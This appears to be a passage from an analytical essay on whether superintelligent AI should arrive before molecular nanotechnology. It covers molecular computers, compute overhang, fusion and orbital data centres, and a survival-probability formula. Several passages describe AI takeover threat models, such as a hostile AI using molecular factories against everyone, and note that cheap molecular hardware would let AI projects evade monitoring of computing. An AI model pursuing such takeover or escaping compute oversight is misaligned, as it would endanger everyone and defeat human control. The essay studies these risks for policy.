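The saving in money would be even larger. Suppose an accelerator costs $40,000, lasts four years and does 2 × 10^15 operations a second. It draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The purchase and electricity together come to about $11,000 a year. The same 1.5 kilowatts would run 25 billion of Drexler's processors, weighing 2.5 milligrams in total. At $1,000 a kilogram, the highest price that meets Snodin's definition of consequential manufacturing, they would cost a quarter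 of a cent. The owner would get about 12,500 times as much computing for $1,050 a year, nearly all of it for electricity. Computing would be about 130,000 times cheaper, or about 1,300 times cheaper if Drexler's efficiency figure is a hundred times too high.

AI also needs a lot of memory, but that would take up little room. Freitas puts the capacity of Drexler's mechanical storage at about 10 million bits per cubic micron, so an AI model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would fit in a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide.

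Cooling would be harder. In *Singularity*, a post to an email list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. Freitas's figures agree if a brain does the equivalent of 10^16 operations a second, which is within the range of 10^14 to 10^17 that Bostrom (1998) considered in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. But a solid cubic centimetre of these processors would give off about a megawatt of heat, so engineers would have to spread them thinly through a cooling system.

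A slower computer could use much less energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A reversible computer avoids most of that loss by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, and Freitas reports Ralph Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction at least a hundredfold. Merkle, Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints*, later designed logic gates from stiff links that turn on single chemical bonds. They estimated that the energy E lost to friction in one operation and the time t it takes are related by:

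E × t ≈ 10^-34 joule-seconds

Running at half the speed therefore halves the energy lost per operation. At 100 million operations a second, a gate would lose about 10^-26 joules per operation, more than 100,000 times less than the heat from erasing one bit. A molecular factory could make up for the lost speed by producing more gates. But the estimate comes from a simulation of one isolated joint. Joints in a real computer could disturb their neighbours, and the mechanism driving them would have to recover almost all the energy it put in. Part of one gate contains about 120,000 atoms, compared with 18 in the Ottawa researchers' largest carbon pattern.

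A molecular factory could probably make better computers than mechanical ones. Freitas thought electronic devices might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than sliding rods, but rods are easier to model.

Ordinary chips would need about 14 more doublings in efficiency to reach Drexler's figure, though a first, crude molecular factory might not beat them. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post on nanotechnology objected that it would not suddenly provide far more computing power, because ordinary chips would keep shrinking anyway. Chips have improved a great deal since then. Snodin very tentatively guesses that better computers would come before advanced nanotechnology affected weapons.

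### More computing, less understanding

In 2006 Yudkowsky argued that any technology that increases computing power makes AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. With enough computing power, a developer can try enormous numbers of designs and keep whatever works without understanding why. He also suggested that as computing power grows, it takes less intelligence to destroy the world.

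Much of the progress since then supports the first half of his claim. Developers have produced many AI abilities by training similar kinds of models on more data with more chips, and they still cannot fully explain what happens inside the models. Better methods and more computing can also substitute for each other. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that American AI companies cut the cost of a given level of ability tenfold a year. At that rate, making computing 130,000 times cheaper would equal about five years of these cost reductions.

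The second half of his claim is too strong, because safety researchers use computing to test models, study their internal workings and have one AI check another. Still, a developer that suddenly had thousands of times as much computing would probably use most of it to make AI more capable, unless someone required otherwise. Faster hardware would also leave researchers less time to understand AI.

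Cheap hardware would also let many more groups develop AI. According to Second Thoughts, developing a leading model costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. At 1/130,000 of the price, $1 billion of computing would cost less than $8,000. A small group would still need data, skilled people and time for failed experiments, but it could afford the computing.

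### Hardware overhang

In a hardware overhang, far more computing power exists than AI needs once someone finds the right method. The danger, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, is that as soon as one powerful AI system existed, there would probably be many.

Suppose a company trains an AI on 100,000 accelerators, and each working copy needs ten. When training ends, the company can run 10,000 copies on the same hardware. If by then it had replaced the accelerators with molecular computers 12,500 times as powerful, it could run 125 million copies. The first AGI would then go almost overnight from a laboratory result to a workforce larger than most countries'.

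Because writers use "compute overhang" in several ways, the short post *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests defining it by how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. On that definition, a working molecular factory would create an overhang even if nobody yet knew how to build AGI. Second Thoughts estimates that AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, a 12,500-fold increase would take about eight years, while a factory that copies itself in days might provide it within months.

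But cheap hardware does not necessarily cause a sudden jump. If AI developers can use each new batch of computers, AI improves as the hardware spreads, and AGI arrives sooner but more gradually. A large overhang of unused hardware builds up only if something else is holding AI back, such as a missing idea or a legal limit on training.

A pause in AI development could therefore make the jump larger. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing at the end. Others in that debate expected no such jump, because hardware was already scarce. The 64-fold estimate also assumes chipmakers would keep improving AI chips while nobody could use them for training, and they might not. Molecular manufacturing would be a greater problem,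 because its makers would have many reasons besides AI to develop it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that overhang would not matter if the limits on training were stable and nobody could evade them.

AI hardware is now scarce. Second Thoughts describes an overhang in 2022, when factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year and could switch to AI. Since then the supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold, but demand has grown faster. Rental prices for four-year-old chips have risen, and one analyst expects AI to use 69 percent of the world's memory chip production in 2027. With little idle hardware available, an AGI built now would spread more slowly than one built after a molecular factory existed.

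### Whether more hardware is bad on balance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was probably undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide, summarises his reasons and adds some objections. Bostrom feared that an overhang would leave less time to respond, make it harder to limit the hardware an AI could reach, and help small projects, which he thought less likely to care about safety. He saw one possible advantage in a very fast transition, which is more likely to leave one project or AI in control and so could prevent a dangerous contest between several, but this is an advantage only if the winner is trustworthy.

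The guide questions his assumption that people already have most of the benefits they will get from better hardware. Someone in the 1960s might also have thought the world had enough computing, without foreseeing that computers would make the internet possible and that the internet would help people find one another and discuss the risks of AI. Molecular computers might likewise improve medicine or help people make better decisions in ways nobody has thought of.

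The guide also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but see no sign of a civilisation that has spread across space, so something must make it extremely rare for a star to produce one. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is unlikely to be the kind of AI that takes over and then spreads through the universe, because its spread would be visible too. On this view, people should worry less about AI and more about disasters that might come first, which weakens the case against faster hardware.

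This argument is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The obstacle may be far in the past, such as the origin of life, in which case the empty sky is weak evidence about present dangers. Commenters on the guide also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and never spread into space. Bostrom's practical concerns about speed and control seem a better basis for deciding how to treat molecular computers.

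### Brain scanning and emulated minds

Molecular manufacturing might also let people create digital minds without discovering how intelligence works. They would scan a human brain in enough detail to copy its structure, then simulate it on a computer. The simulation, called an emulation or upload, would think as the original person did if it were accurate enough.

In *Singularity*, Bostrom used this possibility to argue that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence even if programmers made no progress:

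1. Researchers build a general-purpose molecular assembler.
2. They use it to scan brains and to make very fast computers.
3. They run the best human minds a million times faster than normal, so that each experiences more than 2,000 years in a day.
4. The emulated people design better computers, test them in molecular laboratories that work at similar speeds, and move onto them.

He thought the last two steps could take less than 24 hours, though slow experiments and construction would delay emulated engineers as much as an AGI. The argument does not depend on a breakthrough in AI, which made it more persuasive in 1998 than it is now.

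In 2002, Bostrom named uploading as "the main possible exception" to his view that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. If it were important to reach superintelligence through human minds instead of artificial ones, early nanotechnology could be worth having, since it would make uploading much easier. *Superintelligence 27* gives his later, more doubtful view of the benefits. People understand how human minds perform better than they understand a new kind of AI, but they might not know how an emulation would behave after someone modified it. An emulation might inherit human values, but a crude copy good enough for paid work might lose some of them, and humans are often not very nice. Emulations might also make the transition slower and easier to control. According to the guide, they could instead make it faster and harder to control, because a slight improvement in scanning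 might turn a useless result into a working mind.

If brain emulation came first, emulated researchers would probably still build AI eventually, so humanity would face two transitions instead of one. The second might be easier, because the minds managing it would already be fast and numerous. But people trying to emulate a brain could learn enough to build an AI that borrows some of its methods before they can copy a whole person. Bostrom considered this outcome probably bad, because such an AI might have neither human values nor a design that anyone understood.

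Yudkowsky thought that outcome much more likely than a successful upload. Long before anyone could scan a whole brain, researchers would have detailed pictures of its circuits and far more computing than they needed for AI. He compared improving an upload to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft from scratch.

Progress since then supports his view. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts. AI systems that do not copy any particular brain already do much skilled work. If a molecular factory became available now, AI companies could use the computers it made as soon as they had adapted their software, while brain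 researchers would still have to invent the scanner. Early nanotechnology would therefore probably bring AGI before emulation, unless governments restricted AI but let brain research continue.

### The price of electricity and the wait for it

Free electricity would make AI computing only about a tenth cheaper. The accelerator in the earlier example costs $10,000 a year to buy and $1,050 a year to power. These are round numbers, but power remains the smaller cost under quite different assumptions, until the hardware itself becomes almost free:

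| Assumption | Hardware per year | Power per year | Power's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $10,000 | $1,050 | 10% |
| Electricity costs three times as much | $10,000 | $3,150 | 24% |
| The accelerator lasts eight years | $5,000 | $1,050 | 17% |
| A molecular factory makes the hardware | Almost nothing | $1,050 | Nearly 100% |

The first fusion plants would probably charge more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, since construction alone could cost 9 cents. An AI company might still buy from one, because waiting for power costs far more than the power itself. If an accelerator with a four-year life sits unused for a year, its owner loses $10,000, enough to pay for more than nine years of its electricity. The owner would do better to pay an extra 70 cents per kilowatt-hour for that year than to leave it idle.

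A one-gigawatt data centre has room for about 670,000 such accelerators, worth $27 billion, so a year's delay would waste nearly $7 billion. Companies can avoid some of this loss by ordering chips later, but then they lose sales to competitors. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that in April 2026 several leading AI companies were worried that they had not secured enough energy, chips or data centre leases.

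Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and the Department of Energy expects them to use 6.7 to 12 percent in 2028, according to El Español's *El primer "centro de datos" espacial de Google* (2026). The United States uses about 450 gigawatts on average, so data centres would need 10 to 34 gigawatts more in 2028 than in 2023, even if total consumption did not grow. Supplying that from fusion would take 26 to 86 plants of ARC's size running continuously, and the first is not due until the early 2030s.

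American power plants also often wait several years to join the grid, and a fusion plant could face the same delay unless it was built beside a data centre and supplied it directly. Local opposition adds to the delay. El Español reports that American voters are uniting against data centres because of higher bills, water use and noise, and a compact fusion plant would help with the bills but not the noise.

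Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* shows that large data centres take years to build even when a company has the money. The developer Crusoe planned to expand a campus in Texas to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. Meta's Hyperion, which will be larger than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four or five years. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. If chips were the scarcest input, companies couldn't use the extra electricity.

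Technology companies' fusion contracts are small by comparison. Microsoft's deal with Helion is for 50 megawatts, enough for about 33,000 of these accelerators. In 2025 Google agreed to buy 200 megawatts, half of ARC's planned output. These contracts help fusion companies raise money, so AI is probably speeding up fusion more than fusion will speed up AI this decade.

Fusion would matter more after molecular manufacturing. When hardware costs almost nothing, the amount of computing depends on energy and cooling, and a country with twice the electricity could run twice the AI. The two technologies together could speed up AI far more than fusion alone.

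### Data centres in orbit

A satellite in a suitable orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection or local planning permission. El Español reports that Google calculates a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to fly satellites in close groups of 81 and link their AI chips by laser.

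Google's first Suncatcher prototype was launched on 1 October 2026 on a SpaceX rocket. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reports that Google built it with the satellite company Planet and fitted it with four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite ran a small language model and sent back a haiku. The satellite's panels supply at most 1 kilowatt, and it can use only one chip at a time, for 15 or 20 minutes before a break. The test showed that a chip works in orbit for short periods, so *Pings in space*, an article from the Australian Computer Society's (ACS) magazine, goes too far in saying that Google has confirmed the viability of large data centres in space. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Google is taking the data center race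 off-planet*, says the experiments will last a year.

Other companies have different designs. Starcloud put an ordinary Nvidia accelerator into orbit in 2025, and investors now value the company at $2.3 billion, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*. Cowboy Space plans a rocket that would carry five racks of accelerators, and the rocket's upper stage would become the data centre, according to The Vanguard USA. SpaceX also plans orbital data centres, but its satellites would be too far apart to share work effectively.

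Sharing work matters most in training, when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions is easier to split up, because a single satellite can handle a whole request. If each of Google's 81 satellites carried 50 chips, the group would have about 4,000, compared with hundreds of thousands in a large data centre on the ground. Early orbital computers are therefore more likely to run trained models than to train new ones.

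Heat is a serious constraint on data centres in space. ACS says a TPU can produce more than 100,000 watts per square metre, while a radiator in space gets rid of only about 300. At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would need 3.3 square kilometres of radiators, compared with 2.4 square kilometres of solar panels to power it. Hotter radiators could be smaller, since warming them from 20°C to 60°C increases the heat they emit by about two thirds, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

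Whether computing in orbit makes economic sense depends on the weight of the panels, radiators and chips that have to be launched. At an optimistic 10 kilograms per kilowatt, each 1.5-kilowatt accelerator needs 15 kilograms of satellite. Launching that costs $60,000 at today's price of about $4,000 a kilogram, which is more than the accelerator itself costs. Powering the accelerator on the ground for four years costs $4,200, so launch would have to fall below $280 a kilogram to cost less than the electricity it saves. These figures leave out the cost of making the satellite and the savings from not needing a building on the ground.

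Starship might eventually reach such a price. The Vanguard USA reports that Suncatcher researchers expect Starship to need 1,800 flights to achieve cost reductions like those of SpaceX's earlier rockets. That would take about eleven years at the Falcon 9's present launch rate. Google is designing a system that would make economic sense in the 2030s.

Radiation and the lack of repairs add to the cost. Radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory and corrupt a calculation without anyone noticing. Google's tests on the ground suggested this would have little effect on running models but would be a bigger problem for training. Tests at the University of California, Davis found that the chips could survive more radiation than they would receive in five years. Chips also fail for ordinary reasons, and nobody can go up to replace them. If 5 percent failed each year, about a fifth would be out of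 use after four years.

Cheap launch would do little for AI development over the next several years. Orbital data centers could become important in the 2030s if rockets became cheap while opposition or power shortages kept blocking sites on the ground.

### Keeping track of who has computing power

Governments could track large AI projects today because the hardware is hard to make and hard to hide. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and only a few suppliers make the machines that produce them. A large data centre draws hundreds of megawatts and takes years to build. However, Second Thoughts says that many of China's AI data centres use smuggled chips, so existing controls already fail to stop some chips from getting through.

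Fusion would change this only slightly. A data centre with its own fusion plant would not show up in a utility's records, but inspectors could still detect the buildings and the heat they gave off.

Orbital data centres would be easy to find but difficult to inspect. Telescopes can track satellites with square kilometres of solar panels, and few companies can launch them. But inspectors could not visit to check which chips they carried or what they were running, and nobody could cut off their power from the ground. Governments could block the radio and laser links at ground stations, if the countries hosting the stations agreed. They could also require inspections before launch. Rivalry may make such agreements harder to reach. The Vanguard USA reports that NASA's administrator has urged the United States to compete in orbital computing as China builds its own industry.

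Molecular manufacturing would make monitoring far harder. The 670,000 accelerators in a one-gigawatt data centre together do about 1.3 × 10^21 operations a second. On Freitas's figures, Drexler's processors could match that with about 80 kilowatts, roughly what 70 American homes use, and would weigh little more than a tenth of a gram in total. If reversible computing cut the energy a further hundredfold, one home's electricity supply would be enough. An inspector looking for large buildings, high power use or shipments of chips would find nothing unusual.

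The molecular factories might be no easier to find. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that governments might allow molecular assemblers but temporarily restrict what people could do with them, under thorough monitoring. A limit on computing could work the same way, with factories designed not to make powerful processors without permission. But people would have to build that restriction into the first factories, since anyone with an unrestricted one could use it to make more.

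## The case for meeting AI before molecular nanotechnology

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before molecular nanotechnology partly because molecular factories would make AI cheaper to build and harder to monitor. Their main reason was that a superintelligence with good aims could help people survive molecular manufacturing, whereas a molecular factory could not help give a superintelligence good aims. This argument matters only if molecular manufacturing could cause a catastrophe by itself.

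### The dangers of molecular manufacturing

In 2002 Bostrom worried most about bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and copy themselves. He thought someone who released them on purpose might destroy the living world, including humanity.

Freitas had already looked for limits on such an attack in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. The world's living things contain about 10^15 kilograms of dry matter, so at 100 megajoules per kilogram, robots that converted all of it would release 10^23 joules of heat. Spread over 20 months, that is about 2 × 10^15 watts, a hundred times as much power as humanity uses. Freitas calculated that robots working at this pace would warm the Earth by about 4°C, and that faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. He concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined.

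This is only partly reassuring. Early warning helps if a defence already exists, and Freitas called for research on one. An attacker who did not care about detection could work faster, and would not have to destroy everything to end civilisation.

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler treated the danger of molecular nanotechnology mainly as a matter of military competition and arms control, rather than dangerous replicators. They argued that a molecular factory needs no free-living, self-copying machines. It can stay in one place and have no ability to use natural resources, so governments could ban anything that resembled a dangerous replicator without losing the benefits of the technology. They also argued that a replicator would be very difficult to build and that few people would have a reason to try, while other weapons would be easier to build and more likely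 to attract money.

Bostrom doubted that governments would always choose the careful engineering that could prevent accidents. States could have used nuclear technology only for power stations, but they also built huge arsenals and kept them ready to fire. A state may even deliberately make its weapons somewhat unpredictable to make its threats more frightening.

He also reported an argument that molecular manufacturing would be worse than nuclear weapons because rivals would have strong incentives to keep adding weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. For example, suppose two countries have self-copying factories that double every three days, and one country starts 30 days before the other. It will have about 1,000 times its rival's capacity until it runs short of energy or materials, and the rival will catch up about a month later. The leader would be tempted to attack during that month,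 and the rival to attack before it fell further behind.

### Four ways a technology can devastate civilisation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a more general account of such dangers. He imagined a history in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed such common materials from the world. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

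Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom calls this the "semi-anarchic default condition". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

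He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and molecular manufacturing could produce any of them:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A version with molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Private factories that can make powerful weapons |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer | Two countries whose factories double every few days |
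| 2b | A great many people each do a little harm | Much worse global warming | Waste heat from factories in every home |
| 0 | People cooperate and go ahead, but the technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A new machine that spreads in a way nobody foresaw |

For Type 1, the number of people with access matters as much as their motives. Suppose one person in ten million would use a molecular factory for mass destruction in a given year. If 100 million people each owned an unrestricted factory, there would be about ten attempts a year, compared with about one every 10,000 years if only 1,000 licensed operators had access.

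Type 2a does not depend on unusual motives. During the Cold War, both superpowers eventually had weapons that could survive an attack, especially missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first. Technology that could find and destroy all those weapons would have removed this protection. Bostrom also points out that automated manufacturing might make physical resources more valuable, which would strengthen an economic reason for conquest that has weakened over the past century.

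Not all of these disasters would be existential. Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population, or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Humanity might recover from either. The existential risk from molecular manufacturing is therefore lower than the chance that it devastates civilisation, perhaps much lower.

Preventing the worst cases could itself require violence. In 2002 Bostrom considered what to do if one laboratory had built an assembler, others were close behind, and dangerous replicators were much easier to make than a defence. He thought responsible countries should force other countries to accept limits on assemblers if necessary, even by attacking a country that had not started a war. If superintelligence came first and provided a defence, countries would not have to decide whether to use force in this way.

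### How Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued for AI first

Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a profitable technology everywhere, but thought people could affect which technologies came sooner. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he called differential technological development. He thought it would be better to have superintelligence early because it would speed up nanotechnology research and so shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except possibly through uploading.

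A year later, Bostrom added in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity has to face its risks whether it comes before or after nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, people may avoid the danger from nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it and then face the risks of superintelligence too. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

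Yudkowsky (2006) made much the same argument in a draft chapter, later published as Yudkowsky (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thought the best order depended on whether each technology would help people deal with the other, and had little to do with how dangerous each one was. He thought AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help them deal with AI.

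He also doubted that people could build defences against nanotechnology in time without such help, because attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. But he wanted AI to come first only if it was "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes.

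### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the choice using two kinds of risk, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, grows with time, which is a reason to end it soon. A step risk comes from making a transition and does not generally grow with the time the transition takes. *State vs. step risk* calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

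Nanotechnology involves both kinds of risk. Building the first factories carries some danger, and a state risk then lasts for as long as weapons are ahead of defences. If that state risk is 0.5 percent a year and the defences take 20 years to develop, it adds up to about 10 percent. A superintelligence that developed them in four years would reduce it to about 2 percent.

*Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the book's fourteenth chapter, quotes Bostrom's reasons for expecting such help. A superintelligence could protect people from nearly all natural dangers, and would cause fewer accidents because it would make fewer mistakes and know better when to take precautions. According to the summary, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology.

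By 2014, however, Bostrom seemed less eager to build superintelligence quickly than he had been in 2003. *Superintelligence 27* reports that he judged the state risks of waiting for AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. On that view, people can take longer to develop AI, provided no very dangerous technology arrives in the meantime. Anyone who cites Bostrom in support of building superintelligence quickly is relying on his 2003 view.

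### The argument as a formula

A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. It uses four quantities:

- a is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if it comes first.
- n is the chance that nanotechnology causes one if it comes first.
- r is the share of n that remains after AI has succeeded.
- b is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if nanotechnology came first and humanity survived it.

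The chance of surviving both technologies is then:

AI first: (1 − a)(1 − rn)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − b)

If a and b are both 20 percent, n is 10 percent and r is 0.2, meeting AI first gives a 78.4 percent chance of survival, and meeting nanotechnology first gives 72 percent. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

If b equals a, the factor (1 − a) appears on both sides and cancels. Meeting AI first is then better whenever AI removes any of the danger from nanotechnology (r < 1). This is why Yudkowsky could say that the best order depends little on how dangerous each technology is.

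The sizes of the dangers do matter if AI would be safer after nanotechnology than before it. Nanotechnology first is better if b is below:

a − (1 − a) × n(1 − r) / (1 − n)

With the starting numbers, b would have to be below about 12.9 percent. An order that lets nanotechnology in first would therefore have to remove more than a third of the risk from AI to be worth it. Other numbers give very different answers:

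| Case | Survival with AI first | Survival with nanotechnology first, if b = a | Nanotechnology first is better if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 78.4% | 72.0% | 12.9% |
| AI removes little of the danger (r = 0.8) | 73.6% | 72.0% | 18.2% |
| Nanotechnology is less dangerous (n = 1%) | 79.8% | 79.2% | 19.4% |
| Nanotechnology is more dangerous (n = 30%) | 75.2% | 56.0% | Impossible |
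| AI is less dangerous (a = 5%) | 93.1% | 85.5% | Impossible |
| AI is more dangerous (a = 50%) | 49.0% | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| AI is extremely dangerous (a = 90%) | 9.8% | 9.0% | 89.1% |

The case for AI first is strongest if AI is fairly safe. If the risk from AI is 5 percent, even eliminating it would not justify first accepting a 10 percent risk from nanotechnology. If the risk from AI is 90 percent, reducing it by about one percentage point would be enough, because humanity's survival would depend mostly on making AI safer.

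This is a particular problem for Yudkowsky. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On that view, a is close to 100 percent unless the methods change, and his older argument gives almost no reason to want AI soon. He wrote in 2006 that he preferred Friendly AI first "all else being equal", but when AI is this dangerous, a very small difference in other respects reverses that preference.

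### Whether AI would help even if it went well

The formula assumes that if humanity survives AI, AI then deals with nanotechnology. That fits the superintelligence described in the early arguments, which is far more powerful than anyone else and wants to help everybody. But humanity might also survive AI with several rival countries each controlling a powerful system, and those systems would design weapons as well as defences.

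Bostrom's 2003 paper shows the difficulty. He wrote that a superintelligence with molecular manufacturing would likely lead to weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power without risk of retaliation, a situation he later classed as Type 2a. He also warned that the creators of a superintelligence might make it serve only themselves.

If AI made nanotechnology more dangerous in some surviving worlds, r would be above 1 in those worlds. If AI cuts the danger to a fifth in half of cases and raises it by 50 percent in the other half, r averages 0.85. Meeting AI first then gives a 73.2 percent chance of survival, barely better than the 72 percent for meeting nanotechnology first. If AI instead doubles the danger in those other cases, r averages 1.1 and the chance of survival with AI first falls to 71.2 percent, slightly worse.

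Recent work makes the rivalry seem more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that advances in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of a war between great powers. They also expect the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology to make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. So AI could give many people great destructive power before anyone has a molecular factory. Both dangers count toward a, as does the danger that AI pursues bad goals of its own.

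They propose a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. If this worked, it could prevent a war or a takeover, but it would also stop any one country from building the dominant superintelligence that could most easily limit molecular weapons. Deterrence might therefore lower a while raising r.

How much AI would help also depends on the kind of danger. A superintelligence might design a good detector for runaway replicators, and most governments would probably be glad to install it. Stopping a molecular arms race is harder, because somebody has to inspect factories and enforce limits on unwilling countries. In 2019 Bostrom saw only limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives, which left extremely effective policing and global governance as the general remedies. AI could make both much easier, but people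 would have to give the AI, or whoever controlled it, enormous power. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that weapons programmes are the main danger, a value of 0.2 for r looks optimistic without such policing and governance.

### What happens if nanotechnology follows quickly

Molecular manufacturing, if it is possible at all, could follow AGI within two to fifteen years. That would leave little time to prepare, although AI could speed up the development of defences as well as weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of progress in a decade. It lists the atomic bomb and biological and chemical weapons among the products of the last century, along with penicillin and oral contraceptives. Similar progress in a decade would bring both new weapons and new medicines much faster.

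Bostrom argues that compressing the gap between a weapon and its defence reduces the state risk. If the defence would normally take 20 years longer to develop than the weapon, and AI makes research ten times faster, the gap shrinks to two years. At a constant risk of 0.5 percent a year, the total risk over the gap falls from about 10 percent to 1 percent.

This calculation could overstate how much AI would shorten the delay, because part of the delay is political. Countries must agree on a defence, pay for it and install it. If 15 of the 20 years are research and five are agreement and installation, AI that speeds up only the research reduces the delay to 6.5 years. The total risk is then a little over 3 percent, so r is about a third. Meeting AI first would still be the safer order, with a survival chance of about 77 percent.

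The larger worry is that the yearly risk would not stay constant. If ten times as many new weapons appeared each year, countries might have ten times as many occasions for a dangerous mistake, and the shorter gap would bring no benefit. Whether AI reduces the risk therefore depends on what people use it for first. Even on a short schedule, r could be small if developers use AI for detection, inspection and defence before they let it design molecular factories, but it could easily be close to 1 if many companies and armies race to use AI for everything at once.

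Yudkowsky's fastest scenario avoids this problem, but only by making AI itself more dangerous. If an AI can build molecular nanotechnology within about a week, it will be the technology's first owner. A friendly AI could stop anyone else from misusing the technology, so r would be almost zero. An unfriendly AI could use it against everyone, but that risk is already counted in a. However, Yudkowsky thought that people in this scenario might have only one chance to make the first such AI friendly.

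A slower transition gives people more time to find and fix mistakes in AI, which should lower a. It also makes it more likely that several groups will have powerful AI when molecular manufacturing arrives, which should raise r. The transition speed that is safest for AI may therefore not be the safest for nanotechnology after AI. An argument for the AI-first order that combines the low a of a slow transition with the low r of a fast one needs to explain how both could hold.

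### Whether AI would be safer later

Nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous, so that b is higher than a. Cheap molecular computers would let more groups build powerful AI, and any hardware overhang could make its arrival more sudden. Molecular factories would also already be working, so a hostile AI would not have to persuade anyone to make the parts for its first machines. If a is 20 percent and b is 30 percent, developing nanotechnology first gives only a 63 percent chance of survival.

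A later AI might also be safer, because researchers and governments would have had more time to prepare. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both knew that time could matter, but the simple version of their argument is only about the order in which the two technologies arrive. In practice, putting nanotechnology first would probably mean delaying AI by decades.

Stephen McAleese examined that trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Delaying superintelligence gives people more time to work on making it safe, but also exposes them for longer to other dangers that a superintelligence could reduce, including synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. McAleese concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others together, and to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low. War or a hardware overhang could make a later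 AI more dangerous, while improvements in human thinking could make it safer.

At present, there is little danger that delaying AGI would let nanotechnology arrive first. If AGI's median date is six years away, a simple calculation suggests that a 20-year delay raises the chance of nanotechnology coming first from about 3 percent to about 12 percent. In the starting example, having nanotechnology first lowers the chance of survival by 6.4 percentage points, so a 9-point increase in the chance of that order lowers it by about 0.6 points. The delay would make up for this if it reduced the risk from AI from 20 percent to about 19.4 percent.

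Other state risks would add to the danger of waiting. If nuclear war, pandemics and everything else carried an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, 20 years would add about 2 percent. The risk from AI would then have to fall below about 17.8 percent for the delay to reduce total risk. At 0.5 percent a year, it would have to fall below about 11 percent. Whether to delay AI should therefore depend much more on how well people would use the time, and on existing dangers, than on whether molecular manufacturing would arrive first.

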